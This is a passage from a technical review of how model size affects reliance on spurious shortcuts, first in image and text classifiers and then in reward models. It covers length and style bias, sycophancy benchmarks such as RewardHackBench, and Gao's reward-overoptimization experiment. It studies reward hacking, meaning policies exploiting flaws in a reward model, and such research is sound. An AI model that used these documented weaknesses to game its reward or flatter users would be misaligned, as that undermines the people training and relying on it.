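For images, Pham and colleagues compared ResNets with 18 to 152 layers, VGG networks of several depths, and ResNets and MobileNets of different widths. For text, they varied the depth and width of BERT, a language model from 2018. They fine-tuned pretrained networks and trained ResNets and BERT models from random starting weights. They trained every network with the ordinary loss until it classified nearly all the training examples correctly, the situation in which Sagawa's memorization argument applies.

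On Waterbirds, the pretrained ResNet with 152 layers had a worst-group error about 18% lower than the one with 18 layers. Worst-group error on MultiNLI also fell steadily as pretrained BERT models grew. Worst-group error barely changed on either CelebA task. Networks that started from random weights showed no clear trend on any dataset, whether they grew in width or in depth.

The improvements were small compared with those from group DRO, a method that trains on whichever group currently has the highest loss. Pham and colleagues compared their own worst-group accuracies with published results for group DRO. On Waterbirds, ordinary training reached 39.5% and group DRO reached 84.6%. On the blond-hair task, the figures were 58.4% and 88.3%. But group DRO requires a group label for each training example, which developers often don't have.

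### Why overparameterization didn't hurt here

Extra capacity did harm in the experiments by Sagawa and colleagues because it cancelled the benefit of reweighting, which Pham and colleagues didn't use. When Sagawa and colleagues repeated their random-projection experiment on the bird images with the ordinary loss, worst-group error fell at first and then stayed around 50% beyond about a thousand features. Finding that larger networks do no worse is weak support for using them if a small network already gets half of the worst group wrong.

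In their main experiments, Pham and colleagues also enlarged the pretrained network instead of adding random projections to a fixed one, so the features could improve as capacity grew. Networks without pretraining gained nothing from being larger, which suggests that the pretrained networks' gains came from better features.

A newer study supports the result for networks without pretraining. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) trained ResNets with 50 to 152 layers from scratch, varying the learning rate and weight penalty as well as the size. The larger networks were no better on Waterbirds.

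Changing the training objective helped far more. An ordinary classifier learns the probability of a label given the input. Li and colleagues instead trained models to generate the input given the label, and picked the label under which the input was most probable. On Waterbirds, such a model has to learn the bird as well as the background, because it has to generate both. Its worst-group accuracy was 79.4%, compared with 32.2% for ordinary classifiers.

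The generative image model had about fifteen times as many parameters as the smallest ResNet, so Li and colleagues also compared the two objectives on online comments, using the same architecture and parameter count for both. The generative objective raised worst-group accuracy from 35.7% to 61.4% but lowered ordinary accuracy from 91.4% to 79.8%. The training signal from majority examples quickly vanished in the ordinary classifier once the shortcut fitted them, but not in the generative one. Standard reward models are much closer to the ordinary classifier, since they learn to predict a preference from the text of two answers.

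### Learning from a few hundred counterexamples

In language, the best evidence on how pretraining helps comes from *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020). They also used MultiNLI, but studied a different shortcut. When every word of the second sentence appears in the first, the second usually follows from it. The HANS test set contains pairs for which this rule fails. For instance, "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists" doesn't imply "The manager saw the tourists".

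| Model | Accuracy on MultiNLI | Accuracy on HANS |
|---|---|---|
| BERT base, no pretraining | 67.9% | 49.9% |
| BERT base (110 million parameters) | 84.5% | 62.5% |
| BERT large (340 million) | 86.2% | 71.4% |
| RoBERTa base | 87.4% | 74.1% |
| RoBERTa large | 89.1% | 77.1% |

RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but was trained on ten times as much text. Going from base to large added 8.9 points on HANS for BERT and 3.0 for RoBERTa. Switching from BERT to RoBERTa added 11.6 points at base size and 5.7 at large. More pretraining text therefore helped more than tripling the parameters, and base RoBERTa outscored large BERT.

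Even with pretraining, these models depended on counterexamples in the fine-tuning data to avoid the shortcut, as Tu and colleagues showed by removing them. MultiNLI's 393,000 training pairs include 727 in which all the words overlap but the second sentence doesn't follow from the first. The researchers took all the pairs labeled as not following and removed those with the most word overlap first. Once they had removed 6.4% of the data, most pretrained models did little better on HANS than guessing. Removing the same number of random examples made no difference. RoBERTa large did slightly better than the others, but it also depended on the counterexamples.

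Models need more counterexamples when the counterexamples are harder. Tu and colleagues also trained models to recognize paraphrases, using 364,000 pairs of questions. Pairs with the same words nearly always had the same meaning, with only 247 exceptions. On PAWS, a test set of such exceptions, all the pretrained models scored between 36% and 43%, and size made little difference. When trained directly on about 12,000 PAWS examples, the models struggled to reach 90% accuracy, whereas they quickly reached 100% with the same number of HANS examples. The HANS sentences come from a handful of templates, while the PAWS sentences are longer and their meaning often depends on a subtle difference in word order.

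The counterexamples also took longer to learn. BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI levelled off after about three passes through the data, but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until around the tenth. A reward model trained for a single pass may therefore learn little from the counterexamples in its data. These experiments don't show whether larger models need fewer passes.

### Robustness beyond ordinary accuracy

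A larger network usually makes fewer mistakes of every kind, so it may do better on unusual examples without relying any less on shortcuts. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) showed that for many changes in the data, a model's accuracy on the changed data follows its ordinary accuracy along a straight line. Researchers use the term effective robustness for the amount by which a model beats that line:

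$$\text{effective robustness} = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}} - f(\text{acc}_{\text{ordinary}})$$

Here $f$ gives the accuracy on shifted data that the line predicts. If the line predicts 60% for a model with 80% ordinary accuracy, and the model scores 65% on the shifted data, its effective robustness is five points.

As image classifiers grow, their accuracy on unfamiliar images mostly rises in step with their ordinary accuracy. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) describes ViT-22B, then the largest image model of its kind. It was more accurate than smaller models on unfamiliar images, as its higher accuracy on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, would predict. Fine-tuning on ImageNet raised both accuracies but lowered effective robustness, which is accuracy on unfamiliar images beyond what ImageNet accuracy predicts. *CNS-Bench* (2025), which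 tests classifiers on images with increasing amounts of snow or cartoon styling, also found larger models more robust, and attributes part of the effect to their higher ordinary accuracy.

Pretraining can make a model more accurate on shifted data than its ordinary test accuracy predicts, but this advantage, called effective robustness, doesn't always last. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, found that models pretrained on larger datasets had effective robustness partway through fine-tuning and lost it by the end. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) found that the apparent advantage of CLIP, a family of models that learn from images and their captions, disappears when the comparison controls for accuracy on several ordinary test sets instead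 of one.

Results for text models were similar. *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues, 2020) tested 13 models on seven datasets where the topic, vocabulary or style of writing changed between training and testing. On one task, an older kind of network lost over 35% of its performance, while RoBERTa's performance rose slightly. But the performance drop was no smaller for larger BERT and ALBERT models than for smaller versions.

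This doesn't contradict Tu's results, because a movie review doesn't become a counterexample to a shortcut when an amateur writes it instead of a critic. Some of the tests also had little gap to close between familiar and new kinds of text. A BERT base model trained on telephone transcripts scored 81.4% on new transcripts, 82.3% on letters and 80.8% on face-to-face conversations.

When the data contain a strong shortcut, accuracies on different groups may not follow a straight line. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found that a spurious correlation bends the relation between them into a moon shape. Noisy labels can reverse the relation. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), classifiers learned to recognize handwritten digits whose colour was a spurious feature. When many labels were wrong and the models fitted them exactly, the models with higher ordinary accuracy did worse once the colour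 became less reliable. On satellite images with noisy labels, stopping training early restored the usual positive relation. Preference labels are also very noisy, which is a good reason not to judge a heavily trained reward model by its average accuracy.

### What pretraining can't fix

Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024) argue in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* that pretraining helps a model handle inputs unlike anything in its training data, such as night photos when it was trained on daytime ones. They argue that it hardly helps when the training data has biased proportions and the model is then used on a different mix of familiar inputs, such as one with more cats outdoors.

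They prove this for logistic regression. If training starts from weights $w_{\text{init}}$, it ends at

$$\hat w = w^*_{\text{ref}} + \text{proj}_{W_{\text{ref}}^{\perp}}\, w_{\text{init}},$$

where $W_{\text{ref}}$ is the space of directions in which the training inputs vary. The term $w^*_{\text{ref}}$ depends only on the training data. The other term is the part of the starting weights that lies outside that space, which training never changes. If both length and quality vary in a set of answer pairs, the data alone determine the weight on each, wherever training began.

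The proof applies only when no choice of weights classifies every training example correctly, so it excludes overparameterized models. It also treats the features as fixed, but pretraining a deep network changes them.

Still, experiments with real networks mostly agreed with it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tinted ImageNet photos so that the colour correlated with the label, then tested on photos with random tints. Pretrained models had almost no effective robustness, except when 90% of the training images had the tint of their class. Images with other tints were then so rare that they were almost a new kind of input, and the pretrained models may have generalized better from the few they had seen. Cohen-Wang and colleagues think the same thing happened in Tu's experiments.

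The same limit appeared on CelebA. A CLIP model fine-tuned on the full dataset did hardly better on the worst group than its ordinary accuracy predicted. Fine-tuning the same model on only 64 images of women, half of them copies of the other half with the hair colour edited, gave high accuracy and much better results on the worst group.

Noise may also limit the benefits of pretraining. *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness* (Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral, 2022) compared ten text models and found that pretrained ones were less robust than older kinds when the data were noisy.

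### Texture and shape

A popular test of what image models rely on combines the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Its score, called shape bias, is

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t},$$

where $n_s$ and $n_t$ count the images that a model classifies by shape and by texture. Humans score about 96%, and most image models score 20 to 30%. ViT-22B reached 87%, which was a record in 2023 and seemed to show that scale makes models see more as people do.

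Other results don't fit that account well. *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021) found that ResNets trained on 300 million images didn't score in order of size on this test, although they did on all the others. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025), an ordinary 50-layer ResNet scored 0.90 after training that imitated how human vision develops, and 0.34 without it. With that training, it beat every other model in the comparison, including some with orders of magnitude more parameters.

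The test also has problems. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that it gives the same score to a model that recognizes 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures as to one that recognizes 80% and 20%. Many of the mixed images are also hard for people to recognize. Kim and colleagues built a set of clearer images, with shape and texture shown separately, and measured how highly a model ranks the correct label for each. A standard ResNet-50's texture preference was 0.77 on the old test and 0.49, or almost none, on the new one.

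On the new measure, OpenCLIP and DINOv2, two families of large pretrained models, consistently relied more on shape than on texture. But the more accurate models in each family were better at recognizing both. Texture is often evidence of what an object is, much as length is sometimes evidence that an answer is thorough. A larger model may use the better cue more without using the other one less.

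### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer studies of larger models don't agree on a trend. *From What to How* (2025) collected images that CLIP models mistake for a class because they show something that often appears with it. Larger CLIP models were consistently better at telling these images from real members of the class. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), altered images fooled models about 13 percentage points less often for each tenfold increase in parameters. But the models also differed in training data, and the trend doesn't account for accuracy on unaltered images. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) found no correlation between parameter count and the use of robust features, while the type of architecture mattered more.

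Large models still lose accuracy when animals appear against unusual backgrounds. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) reports losses of more than five percentage points for all the CLIP models in its comparison. For some large models, isolating the animal from its background left the loss almost unchanged, at around 10 points for one model and 6 for another. The loss therefore overstates how much those models rely on the background.

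*Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) gives the clearest evidence that larger models can be easier to distract. It tested Qwen3-VL, a family of models that answer questions about images. Adding text to the image changed the answer on 25% of questions for the model with 2 billion parameters, 49% for the one with 4 billion, and 39% for those with 8 and 32 billion, though accuracy generally rose with size. This may be partly because larger models are better at reading the added text. But the test measures how easily a trained model changes its answer, which is weak evidence about which features it learned to use in training.

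Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, come closest to studying preference data. They trained Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on datasets in which either 10% or 90% of the examples had a spurious pattern, such as an irrelevant date that appeared in the correct answer but not in the rejected one. Accuracy was lower at 90% than at 10% on some tasks and slightly higher on others. They think larger models may be more robust overall but call the evidence inconclusive. They trained 162 models, only one for each combination of size, dataset, method and share of spurious examples, so they couldn't measure how much of a difference was due to chance.

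### When size helped

Larger pretrained networks improved on Waterbirds but not on CelebA, and a likely reason is what they had learned in pretraining. ImageNet includes dozens of kinds of birds, so a network that does better on ImageNet is probably better at recognizing birds. Hair colour is easy to recognize even for a small network, so a larger one has less room to improve. The number of counterexamples doesn't explain the difference, since Waterbirds has by far the fewest and the lipstick task has the largest share.

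But Tu's experiments show that an easily read core feature isn't enough. RoBERTa large surely represented enough grammar to tell who advised whom, yet it still needed training examples in which word overlap gave the wrong answer. Size helped when pretraining had made the core feature easier to read and the training data favored using it.

Reward data may meet the second condition quite easily for length. If the shorter answer wins in 20% of pairs, as in the 1,000-pair example, counterexamples are around twenty times as common as in Waterbirds or MultiNLI. The condition is probably harder to meet for agreement with the user. A pair in which the better answer contradicts the user only works as a counterexample if the reward model can detect the user's error, which a larger model will do more often.

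## How much reward models of different sizes rely on length and style

The most direct evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who trained reward models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on the same comparisons. The larger models' choices correlated less with length and formatting. A smaller study of DPO found the same for length a year earlier. The pattern is much weaker among released reward models from different developers, where a model with 3 billion parameters can resist misleading answers better than one with 20 billion.

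### Fifteen million forum votes

The comparisons came from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where users vote answers up or down. Wang and colleagues paired answers to the same question and treated the one with more net votes as the chosen answer. An asker's acceptance of an answer counted as one more vote. They collected about 15 million pairs and trained Qwen2.5 models on them for a single pass.

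The researchers had also considered Reddit and Quora, but in a trial with 800,000 pairs from each site, the model trained on StackExchange scored best on all five benchmarks. StackExchange's labels also seem fairly clean. When the researchers dropped pairs on which an existing reward model disagreed with the voters, the Quora model improved on every benchmark, while the StackExchange model clearly improved on only one. Trends found with StackExchange votes may therefore not hold for noisier labels.

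### How often a model picks the longer answer

For each pair in a validation set, Wang and colleagues recorded which answer the model preferred ($P$), which answer was longer ($S$) and which answer the voters preferred ($G$). They measured the link between the model's picks and length with the phi coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation for two yes-or-no variables:

$$\phi(P,S)=\frac{n_{11}n_{00}-n_{10}n_{01}}{\sqrt{n_{1\cdot}\,n_{0\cdot}\,n_{\cdot 1}\,n_{\cdot 0}}}$$

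Here $n_{ij}$ is the number of pairs with $P=i$ and $S=j$, and a dot means a sum over that index. If the two answers appear in random order, the formula reduces to $2m-1$, where $m$ is the share of pairs in which the model picks the longer answer. A model that always picks the longer answer gets 1, and one that does so half the time gets 0.

The coefficient tended to fall as models grew and as they were trained on more data. The same happened when $S$ marked the answer with more markdown, the symbols that produce headings, lists and bold text. But the models' picks always correlated more strongly with these features than the voters' picks did. Both the models' and the voters' picks correlated more strongly with length than with markdown.

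The voters' own coefficient is a lenient standard. If a model ignored length, and its accuracy $a$ was the same whether the better answer was longer or shorter, its coefficient would be

$$\phi(P,S) = (2a-1)\,\phi(G,S).$$

Suppose, for illustration, that the longer answer wins in 60% of pairs. The voters' coefficient is then 0.20, and a model that ignores length and is right 75% of the time has a coefficient of 0.10. A model with a higher coefficient than the voters must be relying on length or on something correlated with it.

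In the 1,000-pair example, the small model always picked the longer answer, although it gave length no more weight than the larger model did. The coefficients could therefore fall with size without any fault in training, simply because larger models judge quality more accurately, so quality outweighs length more often.

### The pairs where the shorter answer won

Wang and colleagues also split the validation pairs by length. Very early in training, accuracy was 82% on pairs where the chosen answer was longer and 57% on pairs where it was shorter. The gap then narrowed, because accuracy stayed roughly stable on the first group and rose on the second by about the same number of points each time the amount of data doubled.

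In the hypothetical case where longer answers win 60% of the time, the early accuracies give a coefficient of 0.33. If accuracy on pairs where the shorter answer wins rose from 57% to 70%, the coefficient would fall to 0.22, close to the voters' 0.20.

The order in which the model learned fits the work on simplicity bias, and its later progress supports the argument that training for a single pass over the data protects against memorization. But progress was slow, and a dataset of 100,000 comparisons, a common size for preference data, is about seven doublings short of 15 million.

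### Planted flaws, known answers and opinions

Model size had different effects on three kinds of test. In adversarial tests, someone has deliberately made the worse answer attractive, for instance by inserting a factual error into good prose or writing a good answer to a different question. Loss on all three adversarial tests fell steadily with more training data at every model size. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the models' weakness on these tests stems partly from too little training data.

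On objective tests, which have known answers, as in mathematics and programming, whether more data helped depended on model size. The 1.5-billion-parameter model didn't generalize to any of the six tests. The 7-billion model improved slightly on two and got worse on harder ones, including a set of graduate-level science questions. The 72-billion model improved on all six.

In one of the programming tests, length and correctness had a correlation of −0.62 among the answers written by Claude 3 Haiku, so a reward model could have scored well just by preferring short answers. The researchers removed Claude 3 Haiku's answers.

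In subjective tests, a reward model predicts which answer people or other models prefer. The labels came from visitors to Chatbot Arena (a website for comparing chatbots), trained annotators for the HelpSteer2 dataset, and GPT-4. More training data didn't lower the loss on these tests, and the 72-billion-parameter model did about as well as the 7-billion-parameter one.

Wang and colleagues suspected that these labels reward style. A reward model that relies less on length will disagree more often with a judge who likes long answers. To check, they replaced the difference between two answers' scores, $D$, with

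$$R = \alpha D + \beta^{\top} Z,$$

where $Z$ holds the differences in length and in the numbers of lists, headings and bold passages. They chose $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to fit the test labels as well as possible, so that every model got the full benefit of the judges' taste in style. After this adjustment the 72-billion model beat the 7-billion one except on GPT-4's labels. The adjustment made little difference to results on the trained annotators' labels. But even with it, more training data brought no improvement, and the researchers don't have an explanation for that.

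A benchmark whose labels favour length can hide an improvement in a larger model or make it look like a decline. A similar bias may have affected the results of *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024), which compared reward models with 9 and 32 billion parameters trained on the same data. Policies trained with the larger reward model did better on reasoning tasks but worse on AlignBench, a Chinese-language test scored by a language model. The paper suggests that the larger reward model overfitted to noise in the labels. A scoring model that favours certain styles could produce the same result, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

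Wang and colleagues also used each reward model to select the best of 256 answers to each prompt. The selected answers got shorter on average as training went on. The 72-billion-parameter model's selections were shorter than the 7-billion-parameter model's, so the difference between sizes persisted with this many answers.

### The same comparison on ordinary preference data

Forum votes aren't what most developers train on. As baselines for another experiment, Wang and colleagues trained 7- and 72-billion models directly on three common preference datasets, without the forum data. They report accuracy with and without the style adjustment. The difference between the two gives a rough idea of how much style misleads a model. On a test where the worse answer contains an inserted factual error, the results were:

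| Training data (comparisons) | 7B, unadjusted | 7B, adjusted | 72B, unadjusted | 72B, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 (7,000) | 51.9% | 78.3% | 77.5% | 81.0% |
| UltraFeedback (100,000) | 57.4% | 80.2% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
| RLHFlow (800,000) | 57.0% | 82.2% | 77.1% | 85.7% |

The smaller models did little better than guessing without an adjustment for style. The adjustment raised their accuracy by 23 to 26 points, compared with 3 to 9 points for the larger models. This made the two sizes nearly equal, so most of the larger models' advantage on this test came from relying less on style. On the other two adversarial tests, the adjustment again helped the smaller model more with every dataset, but by a smaller margin.

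The adjustment probably exaggerates the effect of style. It fits its weights to the test labels, so it can use patterns in the test itself, such as wrong answers tending to be longer. Using such a pattern can raise a weak model's score more than a strong one's. Still, this alone is unlikely to explain a drop from about 25 points to about 7.

Memorization could also have harmed these models. HelpSteer2 is small, and the researchers trained on each dataset for at least two passes, although they kept the version with the lowest validation loss. The larger models had far more capacity to memorize exceptions, yet they depended less on style.

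### Length in the implicit reward of DPO

Rafailov and colleagues had looked at length and size in 2024, in a study that mainly asked whether Gao and colleagues' law of overoptimization also describes DPO and similar methods. They used Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and a dataset of preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. They fitted a straight line to the implicit reward, the quantity that DPO uses in place of a reward model's score:

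$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} = \hat\gamma\,|y| + \varepsilon$$

Here $|y|$ is the answer's length. The trained model generated the answers from prompts that weren't in its training data. For each model size and stage of training, the researchers computed $R^2$, the share of the variation in implicit reward that length accounts for.

Length accounted for much more of the variation in weaker models, most clearly in the 1-billion-parameter model compared with the two larger ones. Length also accounted for more of the variation at every model size when the KL budget was small, which kept the policy close to its starting point.

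To explain both results, Rafailov and colleagues proposed that a model relies more on simple features when its capacity is limited, either because it is weak or because it is not allowed to move far from its starting point. This matches the early stage of the forum experiment, when the models had learned to favor length but could not yet recognize good short answers.

$R^2$ can fall even when each extra word still adds the same reward. If length contributes as much variation in reward as everything else combined, $R^2$ is 0.5. If everything else then contributes three times as much as length, $R^2$ falls to 0.25, even though $\hat\gamma$ hasn't changed. A larger model may therefore have a lower $R^2$ because it responds to more things besides length. The phi coefficient has the same ambiguity, and neither study reports the weight on length with quality held fixed.

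Another reason for caution is that the implicit reward is a sum over the words of the answer, so some connection with length is built in. Each model also wrote its own answers, which may have varied in length more at some model sizes than at others.

The same study added a penalty on length when training the 2.8-billion-parameter model. This improved the model's length-corrected win rate, but further training still made its answers worse, so other features could evidently be exploited too. *Reward Bias Substitution* collects evidence that reward models typically rely on several correlated spurious features. Weakening the link between reward and length also doesn't always help. In work the paper cites, balancing the data by length more than doubled failures on prompts that called for a longer answer.

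### Eight released models and thirteen ways to mislead them

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for repairing reward models and a benchmark, RewardHackBench, that tests shortcuts other than length. The benchmark has 1,203 pairs, each with a sound answer and a flawed one that looks just as good. For the legal and compliance questions, a language model rewrote each sound answer to include one specific flaw, and law students reviewed the results under attorneys' supervision. The two versions are almost the same length on average. The remaining pairs come from an older benchmark.

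The score is the percentage of pairs in which a reward model prefers the sound answer. The table shows the average score over all thirteen kinds of flaw and the scores for three of them: citations that don't support the point, reasoning slanted towards the outcome the user wants, and missing caveats.

| Reward model | Parameters | Average | Empty citations | Siding with user | Missing caveats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
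| Skywork-V2-Qwen3 | 0.6B | 67.5% | 46.3% | 94.3% | 71.4% |
| InternLM2 | 1.8B | 70.0% | 95.5% | 51.4% | 74.3% |
| GRM-Llama-3.2 | 3B | 74.2% | 53.7% | 74.3% | 21.4% |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.2 | 3B | 82.8% | 65.7% | 90.0% | 75.7% |
| RM-Mistral | 7B | 71.0% | 76.1% | 80.0% | 57.1% |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1 | 8B | 84.1% | 71.6% | 98.6% | 62.9% |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 8B | 71.8% | 76.1% | 90.0% | 40.0% |
| InternLM2 | 20B | 79.9% | 79.1% | 91.4% | 77.1% |

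Liu and colleagues conclude that scale alone doesn't solve the problem, since the 20-billion-parameter model has a lower average score than two much smaller ones. That's fair, but the table doesn't show that size is irrelevant. The rank correlation between size and average score is about 0.63, though with only eight models this could easily be chance. The two 8-billion models differ by 12 points and the two 3-billion models by 9, so differences in training can matter as much as large differences in size.

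The two InternLM2 models allow a better comparison because they come from the same family. The larger model's average was 10 points higher. It did better on ten of the thirteen flaws, equally well on one, and worse on two. Its biggest gain was on reasoning that sides with the user, from 51% to 91%. Its score fell from 96% to 79% on empty citations and from 81% to 75% on padding with legal jargon. Each of these scores rests on fewer than 70 pairs, so the smaller drop may be noise. The drop on empty citations looks real. Such citations can only raise an answer's score if the model has learned to associate them with good answers, and the larger model may have learned more about what a well-sourced legal answer looks like.

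Liu and colleagues also compared two directions in each model's internal activity. The first is the average difference in activity between flawed and sound answers, for the flaws that fooled the model most often. The second is a "style" direction, which separates long, elaborate answers from short ones. The cosine similarity between them was 0.65 in the smaller InternLM2 model and 0.17 in the larger, so general style seems to play a smaller part in the larger model's mistakes. But the comparison covers a partly different set of flaws in each model, because the researchers chose each model's weakest points.

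The larger model still often favored style over correctness. The hard part of RM-Bench pairs a plain correct answer with a more elaborate wrong one. On its chat questions, the 20-billion-parameter model preferred the correct answer only 29% of the time, compared with 24% for the smaller model.

### Biases that remain in strong reward models

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models for several biases. Two came from the same training pipeline, Skywork-Reward-V2, and were built on Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 8 billion parameters.

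| Measure | 0.6B | 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of reward with length, all prompts together | 0.465 | 0.296 |
| Correlation of reward with length, among answers to one prompt | 0.088 | 0.065 |
| Points of accuracy lost when the correct answer is wordy | 11.8 | 13.9 |
| Points of accuracy lost when the correct answer sounds unsure | 30.6 | 23.1 |
| How often it sides with a user who is wrong | 43.1% | 23.7% |

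The last row shows the clearest benefit of size. Fein and colleagues added a user's suggestion of a wrong answer to each question. They counted only questions that the reward model got right without the suggestion, so a lack of knowledge can't explain its errors. The larger model favored the suggested answer about half as often as the smaller one.

In 94% of RewardHackBench pairs, the 0.6-billion-parameter model scored the sound answer higher than the one that sided with the user. Both tests are labeled sycophancy, but one puts a stated opinion in the question and the other puts a subtle slant in a legal argument. A good score on one is therefore weak evidence of a good score on the other.

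The two length correlations lead to different conclusions about size. The first pools answers to different questions. If some kinds of question get both longer answers and higher scores, reward will correlate with length even in a model that never prefers the longer of two answers to the same question. The second is the correlation within each set of 64 answers that a small language model wrote to the same prompt, as in best-of-n sampling. On this measure, the two models hardly differed. Skywork's developers had already curated their data to reduce length bias, which left little for the larger model to improve on.

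Corrections for length bias can go too far. Fein and colleagues took correct solutions to school maths problems, had a language model lengthen them from about 170 words to about 480, and compared them with wrong solutions of ordinary length. An older reward model based on DeBERTa, a small language model, showed the familiar bias towards length, picking the correct solution 50% of the time when it was concise and 84% when it was wordy. The four newer models did worse with the wordy solutions. Accuracy fell from 84.9% to 71.0% for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and from 79.3% to 67.5% for the 0.6-billion-parameter one, so the larger model was more accurate in both cases but lost slightly more.

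The study also tested two models built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, one by Skywork and one by the Allen Institute for AI. When the correct solution was made wordy, Skywork's model dropped 7.5 points and the institute's dropped 25. Skywork's model sided with a mistaken user 31% of the time, and the institute's did so 58% of the time. Both gaps are larger than those between the Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 8 billion parameters.

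### Two kinds of comparison

To isolate the effect of size, researchers need to compare models of different sizes from one family, trained on the same data with the same method. Comparing released models shows whether someone choosing among them can expect the larger one to be more reliable. A released model's score also depends on its base model, its preference data and many decisions by its developer. If those vary enough, larger models can be more reliable within every family even though size predicts little across families.

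*CodeScaler* (2026), a study of reward models for programming, found that its models' scores on RM-Bench rose with size, from 78.8% at 1.7 billion parameters to 82.9% at 4 billion and 84.1% at 8 billion. But the 4-billion model beat another developer's 8-billion model (81.5%), and the 1.7-billion model beat a third developer's 7-billion model (72.2%). Someone who compared only one model from each developer could have concluded that smaller reward models are better.

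Reward models from the same developer don't always improve with size. *RM-R1* (2025) notes that InternLM2 and Skywork models with 7 or 8 billion parameters sometimes beat those with 20 or 27 billion. The paper's own models, which write out their reasoning before they judge, have 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and the larger ones gained more from training. Both comparisons use average scores on general benchmarks, which don't show how much any of the models relied on style.

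The result of a controlled comparison is limited to the data and method it keeps fixed. Wang and colleagues used data with enough good short answers for a capable model to learn from, and they measured only length and markdown. In Skywork's data, the effort to remove one bias seems to have created the opposite one, and the 8-billion-parameter model learned it as readily as the 0.6-billion-parameter model.

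## How much a reward model's size protects it against optimization

A reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of answer pairs is weak evidence of how it will behave once developers train a policy to raise its score. Training favours the highest-scoring answers, which can include the reward model's worst mistakes. The main experiment on reward model size found that policies could be optimized further against larger reward models before the answers got worse. Later studies mostly agree, although size helped less when the labels were subjective or when the policy was stronger than the model that produced the training data.

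### From a small bias to a large one

Suppose a reward model's score is an answer's quality plus 0.3 times its length, where quality and length are unrelated and both are measured in standard deviations. This model ranks two random answers correctly by quality 91% of the time. The higher-scoring answer in a random pair is on average 0.16 standard deviations longer than a typical answer, but the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers is 0.93 standard deviations longer. That answer's quality is 3.1 standard deviations above average, compared with 3.2 if the score measured quality alone. This kind of bias makes selection less effective, but selection still improves the answers.

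A rare but serious mistake does more damage. Suppose instead that a reward model judges quality perfectly, except that it always gives the top score to the one answer in 1,000 that has a certain feature. If these answers are of average quality, the mistake changes the ranking in about one random pair in 1,000, which would barely lower the model's accuracy on a test set.

| Answers drawn | Chance that at least one is flawed | Average quality of the top-scoring answer |
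|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2% | 0.56 |
| 16 | 1.6% | 1.74 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 0.00 |

Selection improves quality at first, but then the gains disappear completely. If only one answer in 10,000 had the feature, the best of 1,000 would still have a quality of 2.93. A larger reward model could help in this way, by making such mistakes rarer. But a search for high scores can exploit a single weakness, and Liu and colleagues found that each of their eight reward models handled at least one kind of flaw poorly.

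### Gao's experiment

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in reward models. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT in place of human labelers. This gold model scored pairs of answers, and the higher-scoring answer always counted as better.

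The researchers made 100,000 comparisons this way and set aside 10% for validation. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the other 90,000. Then they optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, both with best-of-n sampling and with reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, and tracked the gold score of its answers. They rescaled the gold scores so that those of the original policy's answers had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

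The proxy score kept climbing as optimization went on, while the gold score rose and then fell. To describe the curves, Gao and colleagues used the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the original one, $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence depends only on $n$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

It is 0.19 for $n=2$, about 6 for $n = 1{,}000$ and about 10 for $n = 60{,}000$. The gold score closely followed one formula for each method:

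$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\, d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ come from fitting the formula to the results for each proxy. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast the gold score improves at first, and $\beta$ how strongly further optimization cuts into the gains. (This $\beta$ has nothing to do with the strength of the KL penalty, for which the usual training objective has the same letter.)

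Gao and colleagues chose the formulas by trying several and keeping those that fitted best, rather than deriving them from theory. But they settled on the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, so it probably fails for very small distances.

### Where the gold score peaks

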